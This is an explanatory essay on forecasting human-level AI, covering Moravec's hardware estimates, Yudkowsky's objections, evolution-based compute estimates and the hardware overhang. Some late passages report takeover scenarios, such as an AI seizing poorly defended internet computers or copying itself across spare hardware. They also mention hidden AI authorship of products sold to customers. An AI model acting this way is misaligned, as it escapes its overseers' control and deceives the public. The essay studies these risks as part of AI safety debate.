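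The philosopher David Chalmers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but rejected dates based on hardware. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) wrote that the history of AI suggested software was the biggest bottleneck, since researchers had to find the right algorithms and no one had come close. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. His argument needed only the much safer claim that it would come within centuries.

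Chalmers did not say how he reached these odds, and the slow computers that Moravec described could also explain much of the history Chalmers relied on.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who built computer models of mental processes, hoped the algorithms needed for human-level AI were far away. In a 2008 interview that *Hofstadter on AI* quotes, he was glad that AI still had a "very very long ways to go". He thought people who expected it soon, including Kurzweil, had a pessimistic view of the human mind because they supposed a machine could match it so easily. This explains why Hofstadter would have disliked an early date, but it is not evidence against one.

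By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes an interview in which he recalled expecting that machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. Then programs beat Kasparov and some of the best Go players, translated between languages, and answered difficult questions in ordinary prose. Hofstadter said his core beliefs were collapsing. He was especially surprised that anything like deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Asked about timing, he said part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

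Hofstadter's experience fits the claim that nobody can schedule the ideas, since he had studied the problem for decades and still wrongly thought they were centuries away.

### Discoveries that have to come in order

Mathematicians have the same difficulty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in *The Singularity Is Far* that even the best mathematicians had been unable to judge how far off the proofs of great theorems were.

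Shulman and Sandberg suggested that AI depended on rare inventions that people had to make one after another, which would make it slow as well as hard to predict. They inferred this from the record since 1970. Sandberg wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware had improved a billionfold in that time and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as radically.

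Ten thousand people working for one year put in as much work as a thousand people working for ten. Sandberg thought the larger group probably could not achieve as much, because some insights do not come faster when more people look for them. Researchers also have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before they know what to try next. If AI needed ten such steps and each took at least a year, no number of researchers could finish in under ten years. Hiring more researchers would help much more if discoveries depend on luck, as Moravec thought.

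The billionfold figure overstates the growth in computing power available to AI researchers. From Moravec's 1 MIPS to Shane Legg's personal computer of 2009, computing power grew ten-millionfold, and nearly all of that growth came after 1990. Shulman and Sandberg also had no scale for judging how much AI should have improved as a result.

The idea that AI requires a series of inventions in a fixed order explains slow progress better than unpredictable progress. It is easier to predict when a long chain of discoveries will be complete than when a single discovery with the same expected wait will happen, because quick and slow steps partly cancel out. If the timing is hard to predict, that must be because each invention is rare, and requiring a fixed order doesn't make them rarer. Faster computers can also speed up the discoveries, since many AI experiments consist of running a program and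 waiting for it to finish.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the objection its most general form in 2021, in an imaginary conversation with Moravec set in 1988. Yudkowsky was eight years old then, and he acknowledges in the text that he is not on record as having said any of this. The dialogue is a later reconstruction of how someone could have answered Moravec, so it is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky thought when the dispute began. In a 1996 essay, he had himself extrapolated hardware trends to predict the singularity by 2021, though Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate.

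In the dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms
- how much computing power it takes to build human-level AI at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power but not progress in understanding intelligence. Someone who understood intelligence very well might build a mind with less computing power than a brain uses, while someone who understood it badly might need far more. Moravec's estimate, if correct, gives the amount the brain uses, and the brain evolved through a process nothing like engineering. Yudkowsky agreed that computing power would eventually rise enough to meet a falling requirement, but he thought nobody could calculate when. Hanson and Duch had challenged Moravec on parts of the same problem in 1998.

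Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is about energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also compute in completely different ways, and that comparing their computing power sounds more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

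The analogy with power consumption shows that matching the energy a brain uses does not produce a mind, but it understates what Moravec knew about computing. His work on the retina let him estimate how much computing was needed to match one part of the brain. He had also watched robots gain abilities as their computers got faster, whereas nobody had seen a robot learn to follow a road because it drew more power.

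But his exchange rate covered only the retina, and the objection is much stronger for the rest of the brain. The Moravec of the dialogue argues that evolution is blind, so engineers with the same computing power should not find the design very hard to work out. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, existing supercomputers should already match the eyesight and agility of a spider. For example, the lizard-like robots that the real Moravec expected did not appear even when computers were fast enough for them.

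### What Moravec had predicted

The dialogue also has Moravec predict human-level AI for around 2010, and several commenters thought this was unfair to him. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10^13 ops, a tenth of his later figure, and gave dates for when computers would reach that speed. He wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would do so before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

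The commenters disagreed about when Moravec had predicted AI would arrive. One thought he meant between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another cited a passage about "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. Someone who went back to the book concluded that the forty years referred to the personal computer, and that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have improved a bad argument between 1988 and 1998, after ten more years had made the early date look less likely.

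The commenters seem to have the better case. Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold in those years, but his date for a cheap computer of that power stayed at about 2030. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions on Gwern's website, calls the 1988 hardware forecast remarkably accurate and gives his date for human-level AI as roughly 2040.

If Moravec's forecast was 2040, he allowed ten years or more for the software, so he did not make the mistake Yudkowsky describes of assuming that a fast enough supercomputer will think. But he had no way to calculate how long the software would take, and that part of Yudkowsky's objection applies whichever date Moravec gave.

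### How computing power still limits the date

Even if nobody knows how much computing human-level AI requires, some amounts are more plausible than others. A third character in the dialogue argues that AI was unlikely when the best supercomputers did 10^7 operations a second, and that it would be strange not to have it by the time they do 10^19. Yudkowsky replies that anyone's guess can fall within so wide a range by coincidence.

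Carl Shulman defended a more careful version in a comment on the dialogue. A program with less computing power than an insect's brain is unlikely to match a person. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, so the computation done by every brain along the way gives a generous upper limit on what is needed, since human engineers can plan ahead and should need less. Yudkowsky recalls an estimate of about 10^43 operations for that total.

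Between those limits, someone with no better information can treat the requirement as equally likely to fall within any tenfold range. The chance of AI arriving in a given year then depends on how fast computing power is growing. If twenty tenfold steps remain and computing power grows by half a step in a year, the chance of reaching the requirement that year is 2.5 per cent. If growth slows to a tenth of a step, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. Shulman concluded in 2021 that the next decade or so should be given a higher probability, because spending on computing for AI was rising so quickly, and that later years should be given a lower one if the growth stopped.

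Shulman also argued that computing power deserved the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. Another commenter objected that knowledge grows even when the number of researchers doesn't, because the same people find new algorithms every year, and that the forecast has to allow for those discoveries.

The upper limit has a weakness too, because some methods would never produce human-level AI, however much computing they had. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned a user's own phrases into stock replies, and no computer would be fast enough to make a program like it compete with GPT-3. More computing only helps people who have a method that can use it, or who find one soon enough. Evolution is such a method, but it takes an enormous amount of computing.

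One commenter thought that better software could change the computing requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Computing power takes about 66 years to grow that much if it doubles every year, and more than 130 if it doubles every two years. Given that uncertainty, someone looking at Moravec's graph in 1998 could reasonably have thought human-level AI much more likely in the next fifty years than in the previous fifty, but would have had very little reason from the graph to expect it in 2020 rather than 2050.

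## The case that cheap computing lowers the understanding required

Some people in the dispute thought computing power and understanding could partly substitute for each other. A four-digit combination lock illustrates this. Someone who knows all four digits needs one try, someone who knows two needs at most a hundred, and someone who knows none needs at most ten thousand. Someone with a machine that makes ten thousand tries a second needs to know little more than how to tell when the lock has opened.

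In 1998, Hanson wanted Moravec to provide what economists call a "production function", a model that would have quantified the trade-off between computing power and understanding. Neither had such a model, but a rough picture followed three years later.

### Two lines that cross

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote that the computing power needed to build an AI probably depends on how clever the researchers are, so how clever they need to be depends on how much computing power they have. People usually imagined computing power rising until it matched that of a human brain. Yudkowsky instead imagined the intelligence needed to build AI falling over time, from a level that was far above human in 2001. AI would arrive when the intelligence needed fell to the level of the best AI project.

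The same idea is easier to calculate with in ops. Suppose available computing starts at 10^13 ops and grows tenfold every five years, while the amount needed starts at 10^20 ops and falls tenfold every ten years as knowledge grows. The gap at the start is seven factors of ten. Each year, hardware closes a fifth of a factor of ten and knowledge closes a tenth, so available computing reaches the amount needed after 7 ÷ 0.3 years, or about 23. If the amount needed starts at 10^16 ops instead, the gap is three factors of ten and closes after 10 years.

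| Computing needed at the start | Years until the lines cross | Years if knowledge never improves |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 ops | 10 | 15 |
| 10^20 ops | 23 | 35 |
| 10^30 ops | 57 | 85 |
| 10^40 ops | 90 | 135 |

If both trends hold, the available computing power will eventually meet the requirement. But each tenfold change in the starting requirement shifts the date by more than three years, and nobody in the debate knew the requirement to within several factors of ten. Someone could therefore be sure that AI was coming and have almost no idea when.

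Even the crossing is certain only if the trends continue. If hardware stopped improving after 15 years in the first example, computers would stay at 10^16 ops while the requirement was still about 3 × 10^18. Closing the gap through knowledge alone would take another 25 years. Discoveries might also lower the requirement in jumps, and a big jump could leave it well below what computers could already do.

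Human-level AI can probably run on less computing power than a brain has. In the 2021 dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps depend on the results of others. Evolution has also had little time to refine general intelligence. These are good reasons to think a more efficient design exists, but they don't show how long it will take to find.

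### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Yudkowsky (2006) later turned the falling line into a slogan. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. This draft, dated 31 August 2006, is the earliest traceable source for the wording, though the idea had already appeared in 2001. The finished chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), was published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. A 2023 column in the newspaper BusinessWorld, *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, repeated the slogan and described it as a modified Moore's law.

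Yudkowsky meant the law partly as a joke, but his serious point was that people need less and less ability to cause a catastrophe as technology improves. The rate of one IQ point every eighteen months is not a measurement. Yudkowsky said in the 2021 dialogue that even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to work out when the world would be destroyed, because nobody knows the minimum IQ today. The world has sixty years left if that minimum is 40 points above the IQ of the cleverest person trying to destroy it, but fifteen years if it is 10 points above.

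Very high ability is so rare that if the threshold fell by just one IQ point every eighteen months, many more people would eventually meet it. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 3.5 million should score 175 or more, and about one in 32,000 should score 160 or more. The threshold would take twenty-two and a half years to fall from 175 to 160, and the number of people above it would grow about a hundredfold. IQ tests are not reliable at such high scores, so this is only an illustration.

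*open problems in the law of mad science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the law seriously but criticizes it as vague. The understanding required cannot have fallen as fast in medieval times as in the twentieth century, so something must determine the rate, and the post suggests that this is probably mostly economic growth. If so, the law is about technology in general, and cheap computing is only one cause of the decline.

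In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky called the original Moore's law a "red herring" and denied that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. He had earlier named a law after it, and the two views are consistent because cheaper computing can make AI easier to build every year without anyone knowing how easy it has to become before someone succeeds.

### Search and simulated evolution

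The trade-off matters only if some method lets a bigger computer make up for missing knowledge. The most familiar such method is search, which let Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though its designers could not write down how a grandmaster chooses a move.

Nobody has exact rules for intelligence like the ones that define legal moves and wins in chess. The possibilities also multiply too quickly to try them all. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Baum argued that evolution could not have found its designs by brute force. A piece of DNA only 70 letters long has about 10^42 possible sequences, which is more than his highest estimate of the number of creatures.

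Evolution succeeded because it keeps small improvements and builds on them. Programmers can copy this with a genetic algorithm, which makes many variants of a program, tests them and produces the next generation from the best. They need to know how to test the variants, but not why the best ones work.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that with enough computing power such methods would match or beat deliberate design, and that any good hacker might then be able to build an AI. He thought somebody might build one by accident with a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a global network a million times as powerful.

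### What evolution cost

Moravec thought intelligence had evolved through no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including the failures. He didn't explain the figure. It must leave out most animals, since Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects alive today at 10^19.

It also counts lives but leaves out how much computing each life involved. If every one of Moravec's experiments had been a thirty-year human life, with a brain running at 10^14 operations per second, the total would be about 10^41 operations. This is an extreme case, since most of the animals had far smaller brains, but it shows how a modest number of trials can require an enormous amount of computing.

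Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate that amount directly. Engineers can use electricity and don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, so the estimate starts with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. It then proceeds as follows:

- 10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly = 10^24 neurons alive at once
- ten times as many, to allow for all other animals = 10^25 neurons
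- a billion years of evolution in one year of running time = a speed-up of 10^9
- between about 1 and 10^10 ops to simulate each neuron, depending on the detail

The paper gives the result as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure is right, but these inputs give 10^34 for the lower one, so the paper's figure seems to be a thousand times too small. Over the whole year, the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations. The programmers would have to pay for this training compute only once, and the resulting mind might run on roughly the computing power of a brain.

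In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, computing power would grow about 10^15-fold in a century. Even the smallest corrected figure requires a 10^18-fold increase, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of Moore's law would not be enough.

But they also thought engineers could avoid much of the waste. Natural selection does not always favor intelligence, because a cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and in a dangerous place it may die before its cleverness helps it. Much selection also went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could select only for intelligence and set tests that gradually get harder.

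Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would reduce the computing required, and mentioned 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. If the original requirement is 10^44 ops and engineers reduce it by 5 orders of magnitude, they still need 10^39, which was more than 150 years away at the old rate of improvement. If the original requirement is 10^34 and they reduce it by 25, they need 10^9 ops, the speed of a good personal computer in 2000. The calculation allows both answers, so it cannot give a useful date.

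The computing power required could also be higher than the estimate, which leaves out the world that the simulated animals live in. If intelligence could evolve only in a physically realistic world, that world would have to be simulated too, and doing so in full detail would take far more computing power than anyone could hope to have. Shulman and Bostrom thought such realism was unlikely to be necessary, because an environment built to reward reasoning should work better than a copy of nature.

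They also considered an argument that doesn't depend on simulating evolution, which is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be too hard for engineers to solve. This assumes that engineers are good at finding new methods, and evolution provides no evidence of that. Someone confident enough in engineers would not need the example of evolution.

### Whether Earth was lucky

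Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce people. Shulman and Bostrom objected that human existence does not show this, because any intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. This would be true even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

If human-level intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, programmers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets to produce it again. The computing that evolution did on Earth would then not be an upper limit on what they need.

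Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which many observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like them, so they should favour that theory by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that some readers would object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

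The other approach uses only the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers of a certain kind, such as intelligent beings. The fact that people exist then favours neither theory, so the evidence has to come from parts of evolutionary history that could have gone differently and still left someone to study them.

Octopuses, for example, can remember, communicate by sight and use tools, but the last ancestor they shared with people was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. This suggests that the step from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever brain is not very hard. It doesn't show that nervous systems are easy to evolve, since all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. It also doesn't show that an octopus's kind of intelligence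 could have developed into a human one.

The timing of evolution is another clue to how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. If intelligence required a long series of very unlikely steps, then on the few planets where all of them happened, the last would usually come near the end of the planet's habitable period. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that with seven such steps, only 21 per cent of the successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. The same reasoning suggests that at most one such step has happened in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

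This evidence counts against the most extreme kinds of luck, and it is fairly reassuring about the period after nervous systems appeared. But it doesn't narrow the range of 5 to 25 factors of ten, which is the bigger problem for anyone hoping to evolve an AI.

### Copying the brain

Copying a human brain avoids the problem of luck, because the design already works. It also takes far less computing. By the paper's per-neuron estimates, simulating a brain of 10^11 neurons would take about 10^14 operations per second with very simple neuron models, 10^17 with electrically realistic ones and up to 10^21 with the most detailed. Even the last figure is only 100,000 times the K computer's speed, a gap that would close in about 33 years at the rate of improvement Shulman and Bostrom used.

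Someone copying a brain could do without a theory of intelligence, but would still need a detailed scan and, as Paul Allen argued, knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thought this made it very unlikely that copying would come first. Scanning a brain neuron by neuron would probably require molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, which would also provide computers far more powerful than a brain. By then, researchers would have had detailed pictures of the brain at work for years, and he argued that somebody would already have used that knowledge and the computers to build an AI of their own design. He compared copying and improving a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, which would be harder than building the aeroplane.

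A footnote in the draft weakens this argument by citing Ralph Merkle's suggestion that ordinary improvements in electron microscopes might be enough to scan a whole brain. The scan could then arrive without the enormous computers. Yudkowsky also assumed that better pictures of the brain would bring understanding, whereas Allen expected them mainly to reveal more complexity.

*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, treats the same possibility as a danger. People who set out to copy a brain may learn just enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Such an AI may lack the human values that a faithful copy might inherit.

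### Building AI and making it safe

Yudkowsky believed that computing power could replace understanding in building AI but not in making it safe. He called a safe and well-meaning system "Friendly AI", close to what researchers now call aligned AI. In 2001 he thought that building an AI on a Pentium III, a home-computer chip of the time, would take more genius than making it Friendly. He expected anyone who could do it to be vastly cleverer than he was, and probably to know far more about Friendliness too.

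More computing power would reduce the understanding needed to build an AI but not the understanding needed to make it safe. Eventually, people who could not make an AI safe would be able to build one.

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky argues that anything that increases available computing power reduces the theoretical knowledge needed to build AI. He thought such advances did nothing for Friendliness and were therefore harmful on balance. For example, if nanotechnology produced huge computers before anyone had solved Friendliness, it would make the AI problem worse, so he wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology.

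He had not gone so far in 2001, when he advised against slowing computing relative to other technologies because he expected Friendly AI to help people survive those technologies. Tomasik later took a similar view of hardware, listing it in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* among the technologies that are probably bad to speed up. *Superintelligence 27* also opposes more hardware on balance, though it credits hardware for the internet, which has helped people work on safety.

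Cheap computing also affects which methods people use. The draft calls neural networks opaque because their users cannot tell how they reach decisions. Programs produced by simulated evolution usually pass their tests, but they may also do something that nobody tested for. Yudkowsky feared that the field would end up with powerful techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI without redoing decades of work. This is a stronger argument than the general rule, because people who can build a system without understanding it will have trouble predicting what it will do.

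The claim that computing does nothing for safety is much harder to defend, because it assumes that people can work out a theory of safety by thinking alone. If they also have to learn from experiments, they need working systems and computers to run them. For example, a researcher might plant a known fault in an AI and check whether a proposed test finds it. Repeating this with many different faults and systems takes a lot of computing power.

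Yudkowsky's 2001 plan included precautions of this kind. The AI would count its improvements to itself, and if it made more than 50,000 without the programmers watching, it would stop trying to improve and call them. He also expected it to check its design and question its programmers as it grew. The only way to find out whether these precautions worked was to run an AI that had them.

So computing power can help with both problems, and the outcome depends on which it helps more. Experiments on weak systems are useful if the results hold for stronger ones and researchers have time to apply those results before the stronger ones arrive. Faster hardware may provide the first systems worth studying sooner, but it may also leave less time to apply the results.

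The number of people who can build AI also matters. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that if computing became so abundant that projects could get ahead by neglecting Friendliness, humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects but not if there were a hundred. Good experiments would help the careful projects among the hundred, but they would help the others only if those projects were willing to use the results.

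## The case that a late breakthrough would be sudden

The computers that make an AI easier to build can also run it once it works. Shulman and Sandberg based their 2010 Munich talk on this point. They asked how much computing power would be available when someone finished the first human-level AI, and found that the two sides of the dispute should expect very different amounts.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

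A working AI can use extra hardware to run faster, to run as a larger and more powerful program, or to run as many copies at once. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg assumed that an AI's "effective intelligence" is proportional to its hardware, and that more hardware makes an intelligence explosion bigger and faster.

Suppose first that AI is limited by hardware. Researchers know roughly what program to write but need a machine big enough to run it. They have no reason to wait for more computing power than the program needs, so the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer any project can afford. Sandberg's examples were the future equivalents of Google's servers and of Sequoia, a supercomputer planned for the American government. One AI takes up the whole machine, and its owners can add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware, so the intelligence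 explosion at first grows no faster than Moore's law.

Now suppose that missing ideas are what's holding AI back. Chips keep improving while AI researchers are stuck. By the time somebody finds the missing ideas, computers have been faster than a brain for years, so the project can run many copies of its AI at once or a few very fast ones. This spare capacity is called the hardware overhang, and it could make the intelligence explosion rapid from the start.

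Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gentle intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one.

This argument applies only to people who expect computers to keep improving. Someone who thinks chips will stall soon after matching the brain can expect AI to arrive late but with little spare hardware available. So can someone who agrees with the minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop, who thought computers were much further from matching the brain than the majority did, because late hardware would then be the reason for late AI.

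### How many copies would fit

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it doubles ten times in fifteen years, which multiplies it by 1,024. If the breakthrough came fifteen years after the first brain-equivalent computer, a machine sold at that computer's original price could therefore run about 1,000 copies of a human-level AI. After thirty years, it could run about a million.

The owners of a late AI would have 1,000 copies on the first day, while the owners of an early one could reach that number only gradually, over fifteen years, as prices fell.

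| Years from brain-equivalent computing to the breakthrough | Copies if computing doubles every 18 months | Copies if it doubles every two years | Copies if it doubles every 18 months but the program needs ten times a brain's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 180 | 100 |
| 30 | 1 million | 33,000 | 100,000 |

The last column is there because the simple calculation assumes that the program needs exactly as much computing as a brain does. The project loses five years of hardware progress if the program needs ten times as much, and gains five years if it needs a tenth as much. When to start counting is also uncertain, because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of a thousand, or fifteen years of doublings.

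A more serious problem comes from Yudkowsky's 2001 picture of two crossing lines, one for the computing available and one for the falling amount that AI requires. When the lines meet, the first AI needs all the computing there is, however late the date. A large overhang of spare hardware appears only if the requirement drops suddenly to well below what computers can already do. Shulman and Sandberg's argument therefore applies to late breakthroughs. If AI arrived late through many small advances, those might use up the spare hardware along the way.

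### Who would get the hardware

The table counts copies per machine. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 was partly about how many machines one project could obtain. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest contributions from Shulman and the economist James Miller. In the debate, "foom" meant an AI improving itself very quickly.

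Miller thought a project should rent its computers. If it had $300 million to spend and needed only a thousand hours of computing to prove that the AI worked, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times. Shulman pointed out that a government could give a national project a large share of the country's server farms. A private project might sell music, books and computer games that its AI workers had made, without telling customers who made them, and spend the proceeds on more computers. It might also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives in secret. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that took over badly defended computers on the internet. He contrasted the brains of human ancestors, which grew fivefold over about five million years, with an AI that might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

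Hanson objected that Shulman had made a basic mistake in economics. A project that keeps its AI workers for its own research gives up whatever other people would have paid to rent them, so their labour costs the project more than Shulman supposed. Rivals with money can invest in research too. Miller added that a rival with a worse design could still raise all the money it needed, as long as investors expected it to profit eventually.

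Shulman replied that the leader would get far more research per dollar, because nobody else could turn rented computers into skilled engineers. He argued that capital markets would help the rivals only if lenders could rely on property rights, and he expected governments to seize the technology as soon as they understood it.

Hanson was right that the workers would have an opportunity cost, but that cost depends on what others can do. If only one project knows how to run them, it can sell a little of their work and use the rest to extend its lead. If the method leaks quickly, many projects can use the spare hardware and no single one controls it. The world would change quickly in both cases, because the hardware needed to run the software would already exist.

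### Whether more copies would mean faster progress

Sandberg's reason for expecting AI to arrive late weakens his account of what happens after it arrives. If the missing discoveries have to come one after another and extra human researchers do not speed them up, a thousand copies of an AI researcher may not speed them up much either.

Faster thinking would help more than extra copies. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a medium-sized computer cluster running the right program could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain, because processors are so much faster than neurons. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours.

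In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk about computer copies of human brains, Hanson (2012) thought it reasonable to assume that the cost of running a copy would rise in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. If so, someone with enough hardware to run a thousand copies could instead run one copy a thousand times as fast. This may not hold for an AI of a different design, since some programs cannot run faster on more processors.

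A fast thinker still has to wait for experiments. An experiment on an AI program takes as long as the computer needs to run it, and thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, includes Sandberg's list of possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, such as available hardware, economic growth, investment, the complexity of software, and the need to gather information by experiment. A hardware overhang removes the hardware limit but may leave the others in place.

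Yudkowsky allowed that the benefit might grow much more slowly than the hardware. He described an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take another fifty years. If it got 10,000 times as much computing power, he suggested, it might improve itself only ten times as fast, cutting the fifty years to five. If the same relation held for larger increases, the millionfold overhang from a thirty-year delay would speed up self-improvement only about thirtyfold.

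Yudkowsky thought this could still be enough to start an explosion, because every later improvement would apply to all the new hardware. He compared it to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can set off a chain reaction. But the program has to be good enough to use the hardware, so he would not have feared Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

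### Where the argument came from

Hanson had made a version of the argument sixteen years before the Munich talk, in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an article for the magazine *Extropy*. He thought that designing an AI might be so hard that people would learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they could write an intelligent program. People then called such a copy an upload, and later usually an emulation. Hanson suggested in a footnote that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, which would mean that the overhang for such AIs was already growing.

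Hanson argued that delaying uploads would make their eventual arrival more sudden, because the supporting technologies would be more mature. Delay would also make it less equal. With cheap computers, the first uploads could run very fast from the beginning and gain a great deal of experience before anyone else caught up. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then take almost all the jobs. He saw this as a reason to speed up work on uploading.

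Another footnote makes an exception for nanotechnology. Hanson expected a delay to make its arrival less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would keep improving and nanotechnology would be less of an advance on it. He added that designing products for it ahead of time could have the opposite effect. Progress elsewhere therefore makes a breakthrough less sudden if it does the same job in another way, and more sudden if it only becomes useful once the breakthrough has happened. Faster computers could have either effect on AI, because they can run better specialised programs in the meantime and would also be available to run a general one once it was invented.

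Yudkowsky was already using the term "hardware overhang" in 2008, when he argued for a "hard takeoff", meaning an improvement in AI too fast for people to respond to. He applied the idea of an overhang broadly, to the ordinary computers that an AI could take over or rent, the speed of processors compared with neurons, and the experimental results that scientists had collected but not used efficiently. This last kind of overhang would exist even if chips stopped improving.

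Shulman and Sandberg linked the overhang to the date of AI's arrival, so a view about when AI would arrive implied a view about how suddenly it would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute took up the idea in 2012 under the name "computing overhang". They stressed that if the software proved very difficult to write and came late, AIs could copy themselves across the existing hardware and soon outnumber people.

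### If the breakthrough is a copied brain

In a 2012 talk, Hanson said that an emulation requires fast enough computers, a way to scan a brain in fine detail, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another part of the online discussion of Bostrom's book, notes his point that the order in which these arrive affects how much warning people get.

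If the computers come last, everyone can watch the price of the necessary machine fall, and the first emulation will be slow and expensive. If scanning comes last, powerful enough computers will already exist, but people can at least measure how much brain tissue the scanners process in a year. There will probably be the least warning if the cell models come last, because laboratories might already have complete scans and plenty of computing power, and a single discovery about neurons could then make a working emulation possible.

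The emulation posts of 2008 mostly assumed that computing would be expensive at first. Miller imagined a first emulation that ran on hardware worth billions of dollars and took ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would see that Moore's law would make it cheap, so people would have years to prepare. He expected governments to spend part of that time racing. Hanson also expected the first emulations to cost more than human workers. He thought dozens of groups would try when an attempt with a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The leading project would probably be at most about a year ahead of its rivals. Its engineers would quickly make the emulation hundreds or thousands of times more efficient, but further gains would be hard to find, and regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product.

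Shulman started from the moment when an emulated engineer first costs less than a human one. By then, he argued, a few thousand people would still have been making good progress on the design, and the project could suddenly replace them with millions of copies of its best workers. He described what would follow with three quantities:

- *s*, the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent improving the design
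- *h*, the amount of hardware that the project has
- *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as *s* rises

The project gets *h* × *e* researcher-years of work done each year. This work raises *e*, so the project gets more done the next year. Shulman thought that a steady doubling would require a very particular relation between *e* and *s*. Self-improvement would be very slow with much less hardware and would accelerate explosively with ten times more.

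The equation supports the slightly different claim that the overhang affects how much time anyone has to respond to an explosion, but not whether one happens. In the equation, hardware only multiplies the speed at which everything happens. If a project would need ten years for a given series of improvements, then with a thousand times the hardware it would need less than four days, whatever the relation between *e* and *s* is. But if the improvements would run out with the original hardware, they would also run out with the faster hardware, at the same level of efficiency. The equation also treats a thousand researchers working for a year as equal to one working for a thousand years, which Sandberg doubted.

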